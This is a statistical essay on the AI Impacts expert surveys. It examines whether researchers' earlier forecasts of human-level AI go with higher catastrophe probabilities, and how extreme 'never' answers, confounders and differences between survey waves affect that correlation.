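If belief in powerful AI explains the link, respondents with earlier dates should give more total probability to the two extremes, "extremely good" and "extremely bad". If lack of time explains it, they should mainly put a larger share of that total on "extremely bad". The 2023 respondents gave the two extremes 32% on average, and a little over a quarter of that went to "extremely bad". Respondents who gave 0% to both extremes have no such share and would have to be left out when comparing shares.

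Grace and colleagues note that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. That makes the powerful-AI explanation plausible, but the fact that 64% gave some probability to both extremes is weak evidence for it. Someone who gives 1% to each extreme and 98% to the middle three outcomes counts toward the 64% but doesn't expect AI to transform anything. The figure also contains no information about dates.

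Simply correlating the two extremes with each other could be misleading because the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose all five shares varied equally and every pair had the same correlation. Their total never changes, so its variance must be zero. With V for the variance of one share and C for the covariance of a pair, and counting each of the ten pairs twice,

5V + 20C = 0, so C = −V/4

and each pair would have a correlation of −0.25. Real shares don't vary equally, but the arithmetic pushes in the same direction. A correlation near zero between "extremely good" and "extremely bad" could therefore still mean that some people expect extreme outcomes in general. One way around this is to compare "extremely good" with an extinction question, since a respondent can give a high answer to both.

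The survey also includes a more direct measure of how powerful people expect AI to be. AI Impacts asked 282 respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and estimate the probability that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI's arrival, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Because both periods start when HLMI arrives, a person's HLMI date doesn't automatically affect the answer. If belief in powerful AI explains a link between early dates and catastrophe probability, the link should shrink among people who give similar answers to this question. However, only about 174 of the respondents should also have an HLMI timeline, so a correlation among them would have a margin of error of about 0.15.

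### General pessimism

General pessimism might also explain the link. An early date is bad news to someone who fears HLMI, so a gloomy person might give both an early date and a high probability of catastrophe without having a theory that connects them. Heninger (2022) discusses a version of this idea in AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom*. A general factor here is a single disposition behind many of a person's answers.

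Heninger spot-checked several random pairs of doom-related questions in the AI Impacts survey data and wrote that "they didn't look correlated". This seems to be the closest anyone has come to publishing a test of the link with ESPAI answers. It is weak evidence against general pessimism among machine learning researchers, since a strong general disposition should show up in most pairs. But the check was small and informal, may not have included HLMI dates, and was done a year before the 2023 wave. Heninger was also unsure whether the respondents had detailed views that treated each question separately or no settled view at all.

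If general pessimism explained the link, people with early dates would give a higher probability to "extremely bad" outcomes and a lower one to "extremely good" outcomes. Lack of time would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would need questions that pessimists should answer differently but for which time to prepare for HLMI matters little. The 2023 survey included some, in which 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Neither scenario requires HLMI. If a link between timelines and catastrophe probability disappeared among people equally concerned about such scenarios, general pessimism would be a better explanation than lack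 of time. About 830 people should have given both an HLMI timeline and these ratings.

### Where respondents studied

A third trait that affects both answers could create some link between them. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than all other respondents. On the risk questions, the difference between the regional medians depends on the wording.

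| Group | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree from Asia | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Degree from North America | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought more | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Had thought less | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The group educated in Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave a higher median probability of extinction. This could create a link between the two answers in the whole sample, as region could have in 2016. Region probably has less effect on the long-run impact question, because the medians for "extremely bad" are the same.

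We can estimate how large a link region might create. If timelines and catastrophe probabilities are unrelated within each group, the correlation in the whole sample is

r(timeline, risk) = r(region, timeline) × r(region, risk)

where region is 1 for people with degrees from Asia and 0 for everyone else. People with degrees from Asia make up 39% of those whose timelines Grace and colleagues compare by region. Suppose timelines have a standard deviation of 20 years once we set aside a few very distant dates, and suppose the mean probability of extinction differs by 5 points, like the medians. The first correlation on the right is then −0.27 and the second is 0.11, so region would create a correlation of only −0.03. Doubling the gap in risk would raise it to −0.06.

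The regional gap in risk estimates may well be smaller than the 5-point difference in medians, because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. On the open extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% and the median was 5%. On the control version, 51% did and the median was 10%. The regional medians could differ just as much even if the shares answering at least 10% were only a few percentage points apart. So although region clearly affects the dates respondents give, it probably accounts for very little of any link with risk.

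The regional pattern appears to fit the powerful-AI explanation, but it should not be treated as evidence for it. The group with earlier dates did give higher probabilities to both "extremely good" outcomes and extinction. But respondents in different regions might differ in how they use the answer scale, in their research fields or in what they read. Group medians, like averages from successive waves, also can't show whether individuals with early dates give high answers at both ends.

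### Thinking about AI risk, gender and seniority

How much people have thought about AI could matter more than their region. Someone who reads a lot about advanced AI may expect it sooner and fear it more. Grace and colleagues report a median extinction probability of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, and 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little".

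Their results on the long-run impact question are harder to interpret because two tables conflict. In the first, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than 10% to "extremely bad", compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the second, the median for "extremely bad" is 5% in both groups, which would be impossible if 71% of one group had answered more than 10%. The figures for "extremely good" conflict too. Only 41% of those who had thought a lot gave it more than 10% in the first table, but their median in the second is 15%.

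The overall results also make the 71% doubtful. The two groups have 1,113 and 621 members, so 71% and 34% of them come to about 1,000 people. Only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% or more to "extremely bad", so if both percentages were right, almost none of the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount could have done so. The extinction medians are safer to rely on, and they suggest that people who had thought more were somewhat more worried, but not twice as likely to be.

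For thought to create a link, respondents who had given the matter more thought would also have to give earlier dates, and Grace and colleagues don't report timelines by amount of thought. Both associations would need to be fairly strong. By the formula used for region, a trait would need a correlation of about 0.39 with both timelines and risk to create a correlation of 0.15 between them.

Even then, it would be unclear whether to control for how much thought respondents had given the issue. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may think about it a lot because they are already concerned. If thinking about the issue changes people's views on both timelines and danger, comparing people who have thought about it a similar amount removes a misleading link. But if people think about it because they're afraid, this comparison partly groups them by how worried they are, which makes the correlation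 within each group hard to interpret.

Women gave less extreme answers than men at both the good and the bad end. If they also gave later dates, gender would link earlier dates to more weight on both extremes, as the powerful-AI explanation predicts. But only about one respondent in ten was a woman, so even if women differed from men by half a standard deviation on both timelines and risk, gender alone would create a correlation of only about 0.02.

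Seniority seems to matter little. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave a chance of at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or of citations on timelines, but the timeline comparisons cover only 208 and 229 people, so they could have missed moderate effects. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that most traits "showed minimal influence" on beliefs about HLMI, but in the journal version they changed this to say that most showed no statistically significant association. The later wording is better because a small sample can miss an influence that isn't minimal.

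These traits could also hide a link. If the early forecasters within each region were the more worried ones, but one region had both earlier dates and lower risk estimates than the others, combining the regions would make the link look weaker than it is within any of them. The 2023 medians show no sign of this for region, but it remains possible because the means could differ in ways that the medians don't show.

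### Who chose to take part

A link could also arise from who answers the survey. Suppose dates and fears are unrelated among AI researchers in general, but researchers take part only if they expect HLMI soon or are worried about it. Every respondent who expects HLMI late would then be worried, while those who expect it soon might or might not be. Later dates would go with higher risk among respondents, though not among researchers as a whole. This effect could hide a real link between earlier dates and higher risk.

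Interest in AI risk may have affected who replied, but this is hard to check because nobody has the opinions of the people who didn't. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents using public information. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia also replied less often than others. These differences don't show that interest in AI risk affected who replied, and there is some evidence against a strong effect. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10.3% had thought that much about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The $50 payment and the vague invitation should also have weakened any such effect.

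### Why a link wouldn't show cause

Even if someone found that the 2023 respondents with earlier dates gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, and that the link held within each region and at each level of thought, this wouldn't show that expecting HLMI sooner makes people more afraid. Fear could instead lead people to expect HLMI sooner, perhaps by making them pay more attention to news of AI progress. Or something the survey doesn't measure, such as the views of a person's colleagues, may shape both beliefs.

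Each respondent gave both answers in the same sitting, so the data don't show which belief came first. Changes in repeat respondents' answers could help a little, but they wouldn't settle the question, because the same news could change both beliefs.

An experiment can test whether timelines affect worry by randomly giving people different dates. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2019 survey of AI researchers. They showed people forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. People who saw earlier dates became slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but their views on government safety nets didn't change significantly. This suggests that timelines can affect worry, at least about work. The result may not apply to AI researchers,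 who are less likely to change their minds because of one forecast, and fear of losing a job is quite different from fear of extinction.

The question framing in ESPAI works much like a random change in dates, because people in the fixed-probabilities framing give much earlier ones. If stating an early date makes people more worried, this group should also give higher catastrophe probabilities, provided they answered the HLMI question first. Each group should have about 1,350 answers to the long-run impact question, so a gap of about four percentage points in the share giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance would be enough to rule out chance variation. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, since the framing may change the date people write down without changing when they expect HLMI.

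## How extreme answers distort the measured link

The published results don't include the correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability, but anyone could compute it from the 2023 answers, which are public. However, a few respondents put HLMI many thousands of years away or say it will never arrive, and one such answer can determine the Pearson correlation for the whole sample. An analyst therefore has to decide how to treat these answers to get a meaningful coefficient.

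### Turning "never" into a number

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents type a number of years, and some type "never" or "infinity" instead. In 2023 Grace and colleagues counted these answers as 100,000,000 years. In 2022 they used the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. (Another passage in their appendix mentions only the 100,000,000, so anyone using the 2022 data should check which rule the file follows.)

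Both rules keep respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive, which is better than discarding them. But under the 2022 rule, the largest number anyone gives becomes the value for everyone who says "never". A single answer of a million years would make every "never" count as a million years, even if the next largest answer were 500.

A smaller problem is that the team assumed any answer between 2000 and 3000 was a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey. This assumption is nearly always right, but if a respondent in 2023 meant 2,500 years, the answer would be recorded as 477 years, while an answer of 3,500 years would stay unchanged.

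Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the value they chose for "never". This makes sense for the combined forecast, which averages everyone's probability of HLMI for each year. Someone who says "never" contributes about 0% for 2047, whether that answer is coded as 10,000 years or 100,000,000. The average also covers 1,714 people, so one person's answer can change it by at most 0.06 percentage points.

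A Pearson correlation has no such limit, so someone 100,000,000 years out can outweigh everyone else combined.

### What one "never" can do

Suppose five people give timelines of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 years and catastrophe probabilities of 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 2%. Each longer timeline comes with a lower probability, so the rank correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is −0.95.

We now add Olga, who says HLMI will never arrive but gives a 30% chance of catastrophe. Her answers are consistent if the risk question tells her to assume that HLMI will exist. With "never" counted as 100,000,000 years, the Pearson correlation jumps to +0.77, so people with later dates now appear more worried. The rank correlation also changes a lot, to −0.14, but stays negative.

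If Olga instead gives 0%, as she might on an extinction question that doesn't assume HLMI, she has the latest date and the lowest risk. This fits the original pattern, so the rank correlation is again −1. But the Pearson correlation is only −0.55, much weaker than it was without her.

Both Pearson results come from the same arithmetic. On a scale of 100,000,000 years, the difference between 5 years and 50 is practically zero, so the other five people might as well have given the same date. The coefficient then depends only on how Olga's risk compares with everyone's average:

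r ≈ (y − ȳ) / (s × √(n − 1))

Here y is Olga's probability, ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation (dividing by n) of all six probabilities, and n is the number of people. If she says 30%, the formula gives (30 − 13.7) / (9.4 × 2.24), or 0.77. The other five dates don't appear in the formula.

Trying a different number for "never" wouldn't reveal the problem. If we count Olga's "never" as 1,000 years instead of 100,000,000, the Pearson correlation is 0.75, almost the same. The exact size of a very large number hardly matters, but Olga's answer still determines the result.

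### How distant the real dates are

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzes the dates forecast in the 2023 survey and tabulates the raw answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is a short announcement of that work and its open-source code. The table shows the HLMI answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, in years.

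| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |

A handful of answers pull the means far above the medians. With 875 people in this framing, a mean of 457,000 years implies a total of about 400 million, which four answers of "never" would produce. For the 50% question, the total is only about 1.1 million years, so apparently nobody answered "never" there. Most people gave 50 years or less, so nearly all of that total must come from a few enormous answers, and a single answer of a million years would account for most of it.

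The extreme values for the 50% date, which defines a timeline, are numbers that respondents typed themselves, so an analyst who looked only for the code 100,000,000 would miss them.

In a sample this large, one extreme date is more likely to hide the link than to reverse it. About 410 people in the fixed-probabilities framing probably also answered the open extinction question, where the mean answer was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 points. Suppose one of them gave a million years. By the formula above, the coefficient would be about −0.03 if that person put the risk of extinction at 0%, 0.07 at 50% and 0.18 at 100%. The margin for significance in a sample of 410 is about 0.10. Unless this person put the risk above roughly 60%, the analyst would find no significant link, however strong the link was among the other 409 people.

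### Ranks, logarithms, caps and groups

Several methods reduce the influence of extreme dates. The table shows how some of them affect the six-person example when Olga gives a 30% chance of catastrophe.

| Olga's "never" counted as | Pearson | Pearson, using logarithms of years | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years (the 2022 rule) | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| 100 years | 0.42 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
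| 1,000 years | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| 100,000,000 years (the 2023 rule) | 0.77 | 0.69 | −0.14 |

Only the rank correlation doesn't depend on the code for "never", provided the code is later than every other date, because "never" then ranks last. Under the 2022 rule, Olga ties with the person who said 50 years, so the rank correlation in that row differs. She still has a large effect in a group of six, but among 875 people no single respondent could shift the rank correlation by more than about 0.01.

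The drawback of using ranks is that they ignore how far apart the answers are. About 70% of fixed-probabilities respondents gave 50% dates between 7 and 50 years, so moving from 7 years to 50 changes a respondent's rank far more than moving from 50 years to a million. I think most readers would want this, since whether someone expects HLMI in seven years or fifty matters more than which date they choose in the very distant future. When the data have no extreme values, a rank correlation is also a little less precise than a Pearson correlation, roughly equivalent to losing a tenth of the sample.

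Taking logarithms is a milder remedy. It makes each doubling count equally, so 10 years and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. This suits dates well, because forecasts of more distant dates tend to be more uncertain. But "never" has no logarithm until someone chooses a number for it, and in the example that choice moves the coefficient from −0.19 to 0.69. Even on a logarithmic scale, the distance from 50 years to 100,000,000 is more than seven times the distance from 7 to 50. An answer of zero years has no logarithm either.

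Capping replaces every date beyond some limit with the limit itself. With a cap of 100 years, Olga would count as 100, and so would someone who says 300 years or a million. In the real data, this cap would change at most 15% of the answers, since the 85th percentile is 50 years. But the result can depend on the cap. In the example, it is 0.42 with a cap of 100 and −0.05 with a cap of 50. An analyst who tried several caps could pick the one with the most interesting result, so it would be better to choose the cap before looking at the risk answers and to report the results for a few other caps as well.

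Grace and colleagues face a similar problem when they test whether timelines became shorter between 2022 and 2023. They use Yuen's test, which compares averages after leaving out a share of the highest and lowest answers. Without this trimming, a few enormous answers could have dominated the comparison. The trimmed average for the 50% date in the fixed-probabilities framing moved about 12.5 years earlier, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

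Dropping Olga restores the correlation of −0.95, but the result then describes only people who think HLMI will arrive. The most sceptical respondents probably have unusual views about risk, so leaving them out discards part of what the survey could show. Dropping only those who typed "never" would also be inconsistent, because someone who typed a million years has almost the same opinion and would stay in.

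Comparing early and late forecasters doesn't require a correlation coefficient. In the six-person example, the three people with the earliest dates give a median risk of 15%, and the three with the latest dates, including Olga, give a median of 5%. It doesn't matter how late Olga's date is, because she is in the later half anyway. The result is also easy to explain to readers who don't know what a correlation is.

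Splitting the sample in half at the median treats someone who says 7 years the same as someone who says 19. For well-behaved data, this loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the sample. The median answer in 2023 is 20 years, a round number that many people probably gave, so the analyst also has to decide which half those people belong to. Leaving them out, or trying them in each half in turn, would show how much the choice matters.

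For this survey, I would start with the rank correlation and then compare the early and late groups. Capping the answers and taking their logarithms is a useful check. If a link appears in the Pearson correlation but in none of these, it probably comes from a few people's extreme answers.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

So far each person's 50% date has been a number they typed. For people in the fixed-years framing, it has to come from a curve. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, for which the probability of HLMI within t years is

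F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) scales it so that it rises to 100%. A computer tries different values of k and θ and keeps the pair that makes the curve pass as close as possible to the person's three points. Closeness here means the smallest total of the squared gaps,

Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

where each pᵢ is a probability and tᵢ is the matching number of years. The 50% date is then the t for which F(t) = 0.5.

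If a respondent gives a 30% chance within 20 years and a 70% chance within 40, their 50% date lies between those two points, so the choice of curve can't change it much.

Nora, another invented respondent, gives probabilities of 7%, 13% and 24% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve with a 50% date of 100 years passes within half a percentage point of all three. So does a log-normal curve, another common choice, with a 50% date of about 140 years. Her answers favor neither curve. They stop at 40 years, so any estimate beyond that depends on which curve is used.

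Adamczewski reports that the median fixed-years respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, and the respondent at the 15th percentile gave it 10%. So for up to half of this group, the 50% date lies beyond the last year they were asked about.

The 50% date is even harder to estimate for someone who answers 0% for all three years. Any gamma curve that stays close to zero for 40 years fits almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% after 500 years or 50,000, so the date in the data file may depend on where the software happened to stop searching. A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive. Some people in the fixed-years framing may believe HLMI will never arrive, but they can't say so, and the fitted curve gives them a very distant date instead.

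For these respondents, the stated chance of HLMI within 40 years is a better measure than the curve, because it comes directly from them and must fall between 0% and 100%. It also separates people well. The 15th and 85th percentiles are 10% and 95% at 40 years, compared with 0% and 50% at 10 years, where half the group gave 10% or less. With the 40-year answers, even a Pearson correlation is fairly safe from distortion by extreme timelines.

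### What the reanalysis found about curves and averages

Another weakness of the gamma curve is that it has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that in those cases it tends to match two closely and miss the third by a lot. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. By an informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

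The cause is the use of squared gaps, which treat a change from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than one from 50% to about 60%. In terms of odds, the first change is enormous. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

−Σ[pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

This heavily penalizes a curve that gives a probability near 0 or 1 where the respondent's answer was less extreme. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

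Neither change makes much difference to the combined forecast. That is reassuring about the published HLMI date, but it doesn't show that each person's date is right. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, whereas a correlation uses the individual dates. This is less of a problem for the fixed-probabilities framing, because in the examples where the curve missed badly, it always missed the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one. An analyst could avoid even small errors by using the 50% answer as typed.

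The method of averaging matters more to the combined forecast. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. In the early years, a few people who are confident that HLMI will come soon pull the mean up. In the later years, a few who remain doubtful pull it down. The median therefore starts lower, rises faster and eventually overtakes the mean.

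His preferred forecast also combines HLMI with full automation of labor, so the dates in the table differ for more than one reason.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski is very unsure that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities for each year or of the years for each probability. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. That failed because in nearly any year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and even one such value can force the average to 0% or 100%. Limiting the extreme values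 first would fix this, but he found that the choice of limit massively affects the result, which is also a problem with capping timelines.

Calculating a correlation doesn't require a combined forecast, so the choice between mean and median doesn't affect it. But ranking the dates for both milestones together would affect it, because many people would appear to be late forecasters due to the question they received. The median respondent gave full automation of labor a 10% chance within 50 years, compared with 50% for HLMI within 40.

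The reanalysis covers only timing and leaves out the questions about whether AI's effects will be good or bad, so it does not test the link. Its code would make such a test easier to run.

### Why the framings need separate analyses

The same problem arises with the two framings of the HLMI question. In 2023, the 50% dates were 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing, so someone with a timeline of 25 years would count as late in the first group and early in the second.

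Framing also affects forecasts for milestones other than HLMI. Adamczewski shows that a 50% chance of retail sales jobs being automated by 2043 was the median forecast in the fixed-years framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the same forecast was at the 85th percentile, later than most respondents' forecasts.

Pooling the groups weakens any link only slightly, despite the twofold difference in dates. Suppose the logarithms of the dates have the spread implied by the 7-year and 50-year percentiles in both framings. The gap between the groups then adds about 13% to the variance of the dates, which would shrink a correlation of −0.15 to about −0.14.

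The bigger reason to keep the groups apart is that one group states a 50% date and the other mostly doesn't. In a pooled ranking, the position of someone like Nora depends partly on a gamma curve, while the person next to her may have typed the date directly. An analyst can avoid this by using the typed 50% date in one group and the stated 40-year probability in the other. The analyst can then reverse the sign of one coefficient so that both point the same way, and average them. Pooling would also hide any difference between the two coefficients that is too large to be due to chance.

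### Zeros, round numbers and very high risks

The catastrophe probabilities can't be as extreme as the dates because they stop at 100%, but they are very unevenly spread. In 2022, about a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%. In 2023, about a fifth gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of these respondents probably said exactly 5%.

Ties like these do little harm to a rank correlation. Suppose a quarter of people say 0% and a fifth say 5%. The ties then remove only about 2% of the variation in the ranks. (Some textbooks give a shortcut formula for rank correlation that assumes no ties, and it shouldn't be used here.)

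Round numbers matter more when an analyst divides people into worried and unworried groups. If many people answer exactly 10%, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" describe quite different groups. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same extinction results, but their chart label shows that they counted answers of 10% or higher. Anyone comparing early and late forecasters should try more than one threshold, since a small difference in how the two groups round their answers could look like a difference in worry.

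AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% mean tiny fractions of a percent, since people asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers. It doubts that 5% often means something so small, because someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It also discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

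Taking logarithms is reasonable for the timelines but a poor choice for the risks, because much of the result would then depend on how people had rounded very small numbers. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 0.0001% and 1% is twice as large as the difference between 1% and 100%, and 0% has no logarithm at all. With untransformed risks, it hardly matters to a Pearson correlation whether an answer of 0% really means 0.0001%.

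On the open extinction question, an answer of 100% is about 84 points above the mean, and an answer of 5% is about 11 points below it. Because variance uses squared distances, the first answer contributes about 56 times as much to it as the second. A Pearson correlation therefore depends heavily on when the few most worried respondents expect HLMI. A rank correlation gives more weight to whether someone said 1% or 5%. If early dates were common only among people who think catastrophe is very likely, the Pearson correlation might show a link while the rank correlation was close to zero. That would be a real finding about a minority, so it's worth plotting the answers before deciding that the rank correlation is right.

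The long-run impact question has a further complication, because the five probabilities must add up to 100%. Since the total is the same for everyone, it can't vary with their timelines. So if rᵢ is the Pearson correlation between timelines and outcome i, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of the answers for that outcome, then

Σ sᵢrᵢ = 0

If an analyst tests all five outcomes and finds one positive link and one negative link, both might therefore reflect the same difference of opinion among respondents.

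For example, suppose late forecasters give 10% to "extremely good", 10% to "extremely bad" and 80% to the three outcomes between them. Early forecasters differ only in giving 30% to "extremely good", and they reduce the other four answers in proportion. Their answer for "extremely bad" then falls to 7.8%. The correlation is real, but it arises because early forecasters are more hopeful about the best outcome, and they have no special reason to think catastrophe unlikely.

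Dividing the "extremely bad" answer by the probability not given to "extremely good" would give 10/90 for the late forecasters and 7.8/70 for the early ones. Both are about 11%, so the two groups would be equally pessimistic about the remaining outcomes. This calculation leaves out anyone who gave 100% to "extremely good", and it doesn't measure the overall chance of catastrophe. The extinction questions avoid the constraint that answers must add up to 100%, but each has fewer answers.

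## Whether the waves can be compared

Comparing the waves would show whether the link between timelines and catastrophe probability is similar in each, and whether it has changed as forecasts of HLMI have moved closer. The comparison needs a coefficient from every wave, and it only works if similar people were asked the same questions each time.

### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth wave in December 2024. The results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organizers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

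The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation of labor was 2098, so there was still an unexplained 56-year gap between the two milestones. On the open extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when all three versions of the extinction question are combined. Combining the 2023 answers in the same way gives about 47%. This small increase was enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because answers cluster at those two values. On the long-run impact question, the share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, yet the median stayed at 5%.

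Respondents' views on the pace of progress hardly changed. In 2024, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress. However, the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

Neither AI Impacts' summary of the report nor Portfolio's article mentions any analysis of whether respondents who expected HLMI sooner also gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. The sample is large enough to test this. If 62% of respondents gave a usable HLMI date, as in 2023, the analysis could include about 975 people, and the margin of error for a correlation near zero would be about 0.06.

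| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 2016 | June 12 to August 3 | October 5 to 24 | December |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| People invited | 1,634 | about 4,300 | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the results | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
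| Extremely bad, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% | – |
| Extinction (open), median | no such question | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The number of people invited in 2022 is estimated from the response rate of about 17% that AI Impacts mentions. The dashes are there because Portfolio gives the 2024 answers on extinction but not those on "extremely bad", so no single measure of risk in the table covers all four waves.

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues give an HLMI date of 2060 and Portfolio gives 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding. The combined forecast was 37 years, and adding 37 to 2022 gives 2059, but a forecast of slightly more than 37 years from mid-2022 could reach 2060.

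Comparisons between waves also depend on whether timelines are counted in calendar years or in years remaining. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast HLMI date moved only one year earlier, but the time remaining fell from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. Within a single wave, the choice doesn't affect correlations, because it shifts every answer by the same amount.

### What changed between the waves

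AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same from 2016 to 2023. Its main changes were to make small edits to the task descriptions and to add new questions, including those on extinction.

Earlier questions can affect how respondents answer a later one, even when its wording stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents rated their concern about risks such as misinformation and inequality before answering the long-run impact question. These ratings seem to have been new that year, and thinking about everyday harms first might make extinction seem less likely. But this probably doesn't explain why the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, because if the other half still averaged 14%, those who rated the everyday risks first would have had to average 4%. AI Impacts chose the two halves at random, so anyone with the data could measure the effect by comparing them.

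In 2016 and 2022 the organizers invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the change of venues is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI date. However, two groups with the same average answers can have different correlations, so an analyst comparing 2023 with 2022 should also calculate the 2023 coefficient for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone.

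The shift is more likely due to events between the two waves. ChatGPT came out, two open letters on AI safety got wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. But across 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both waves, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The rules for cleaning the data also differ between waves. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts changed the number that stands for "never", which greatly affects a Pearson correlation but barely affects a rank correlation. In 2024 it removed 472 of the 2,052 replies (23%) because the invitations had gone to the wrong people. If AI Impacts kept replies from similar people in earlier waves, the samples would also differ for that reason.

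The survey may also be reaching fewer researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the organizers told readers of the 2024 report that the sample probably underrepresents them because their companies now publish less at these venues. If these researchers tend to expect HLMI early, each new wave is missing more of the earliest forecasters. Their absence could weaken or strengthen the link between timelines and catastrophe probability, depending on how worried they are.

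### What the averages leave out

If we treat each wave as a single point, with one date and one level of risk, any two waves that differ on both measures have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a straight line. For 2022 and 2023 the correlation is 1, because the wave with the later HLMI date also had the higher mean for "extremely bad". For 2023 and 2024 it is −1 if we use the median extinction answer, because the date moved earlier and the median rose. We can't infer from either correlation how dates and risk estimates are related among individual respondents.

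Part of the problem is that respondents within a wave disagree with one another far more than the waves do. We can see how much more by splitting the variance of the dates into two parts:

total variance = variance within waves + p(1 − p)d²

The difference between waves adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in dates, where p is the share of people who come from the first wave and d is the difference between the two waves' averages. In 2022 about 345 people probably gave both a date and a risk estimate, and in 2023 at most 1,714 did, so p is about 0.17. With a difference of 13 years, the added variance is about 24. If dates within each wave have a standard deviation of 20 years, the variance within waves is 400, and the 13-year shift accounts for only about 6% of the total. If the risk answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the five-point fall in the mean accounts for about 1% of the variance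 in risk. The link between dates and risk depends on the remaining variation, which the averages don't capture.

### Testing whether two correlations differ

Once an analyst has a coefficient from each of two waves, the standard way to compare them is to apply Fisher's transformation to both and divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (f(r₁) − f(r₂)) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

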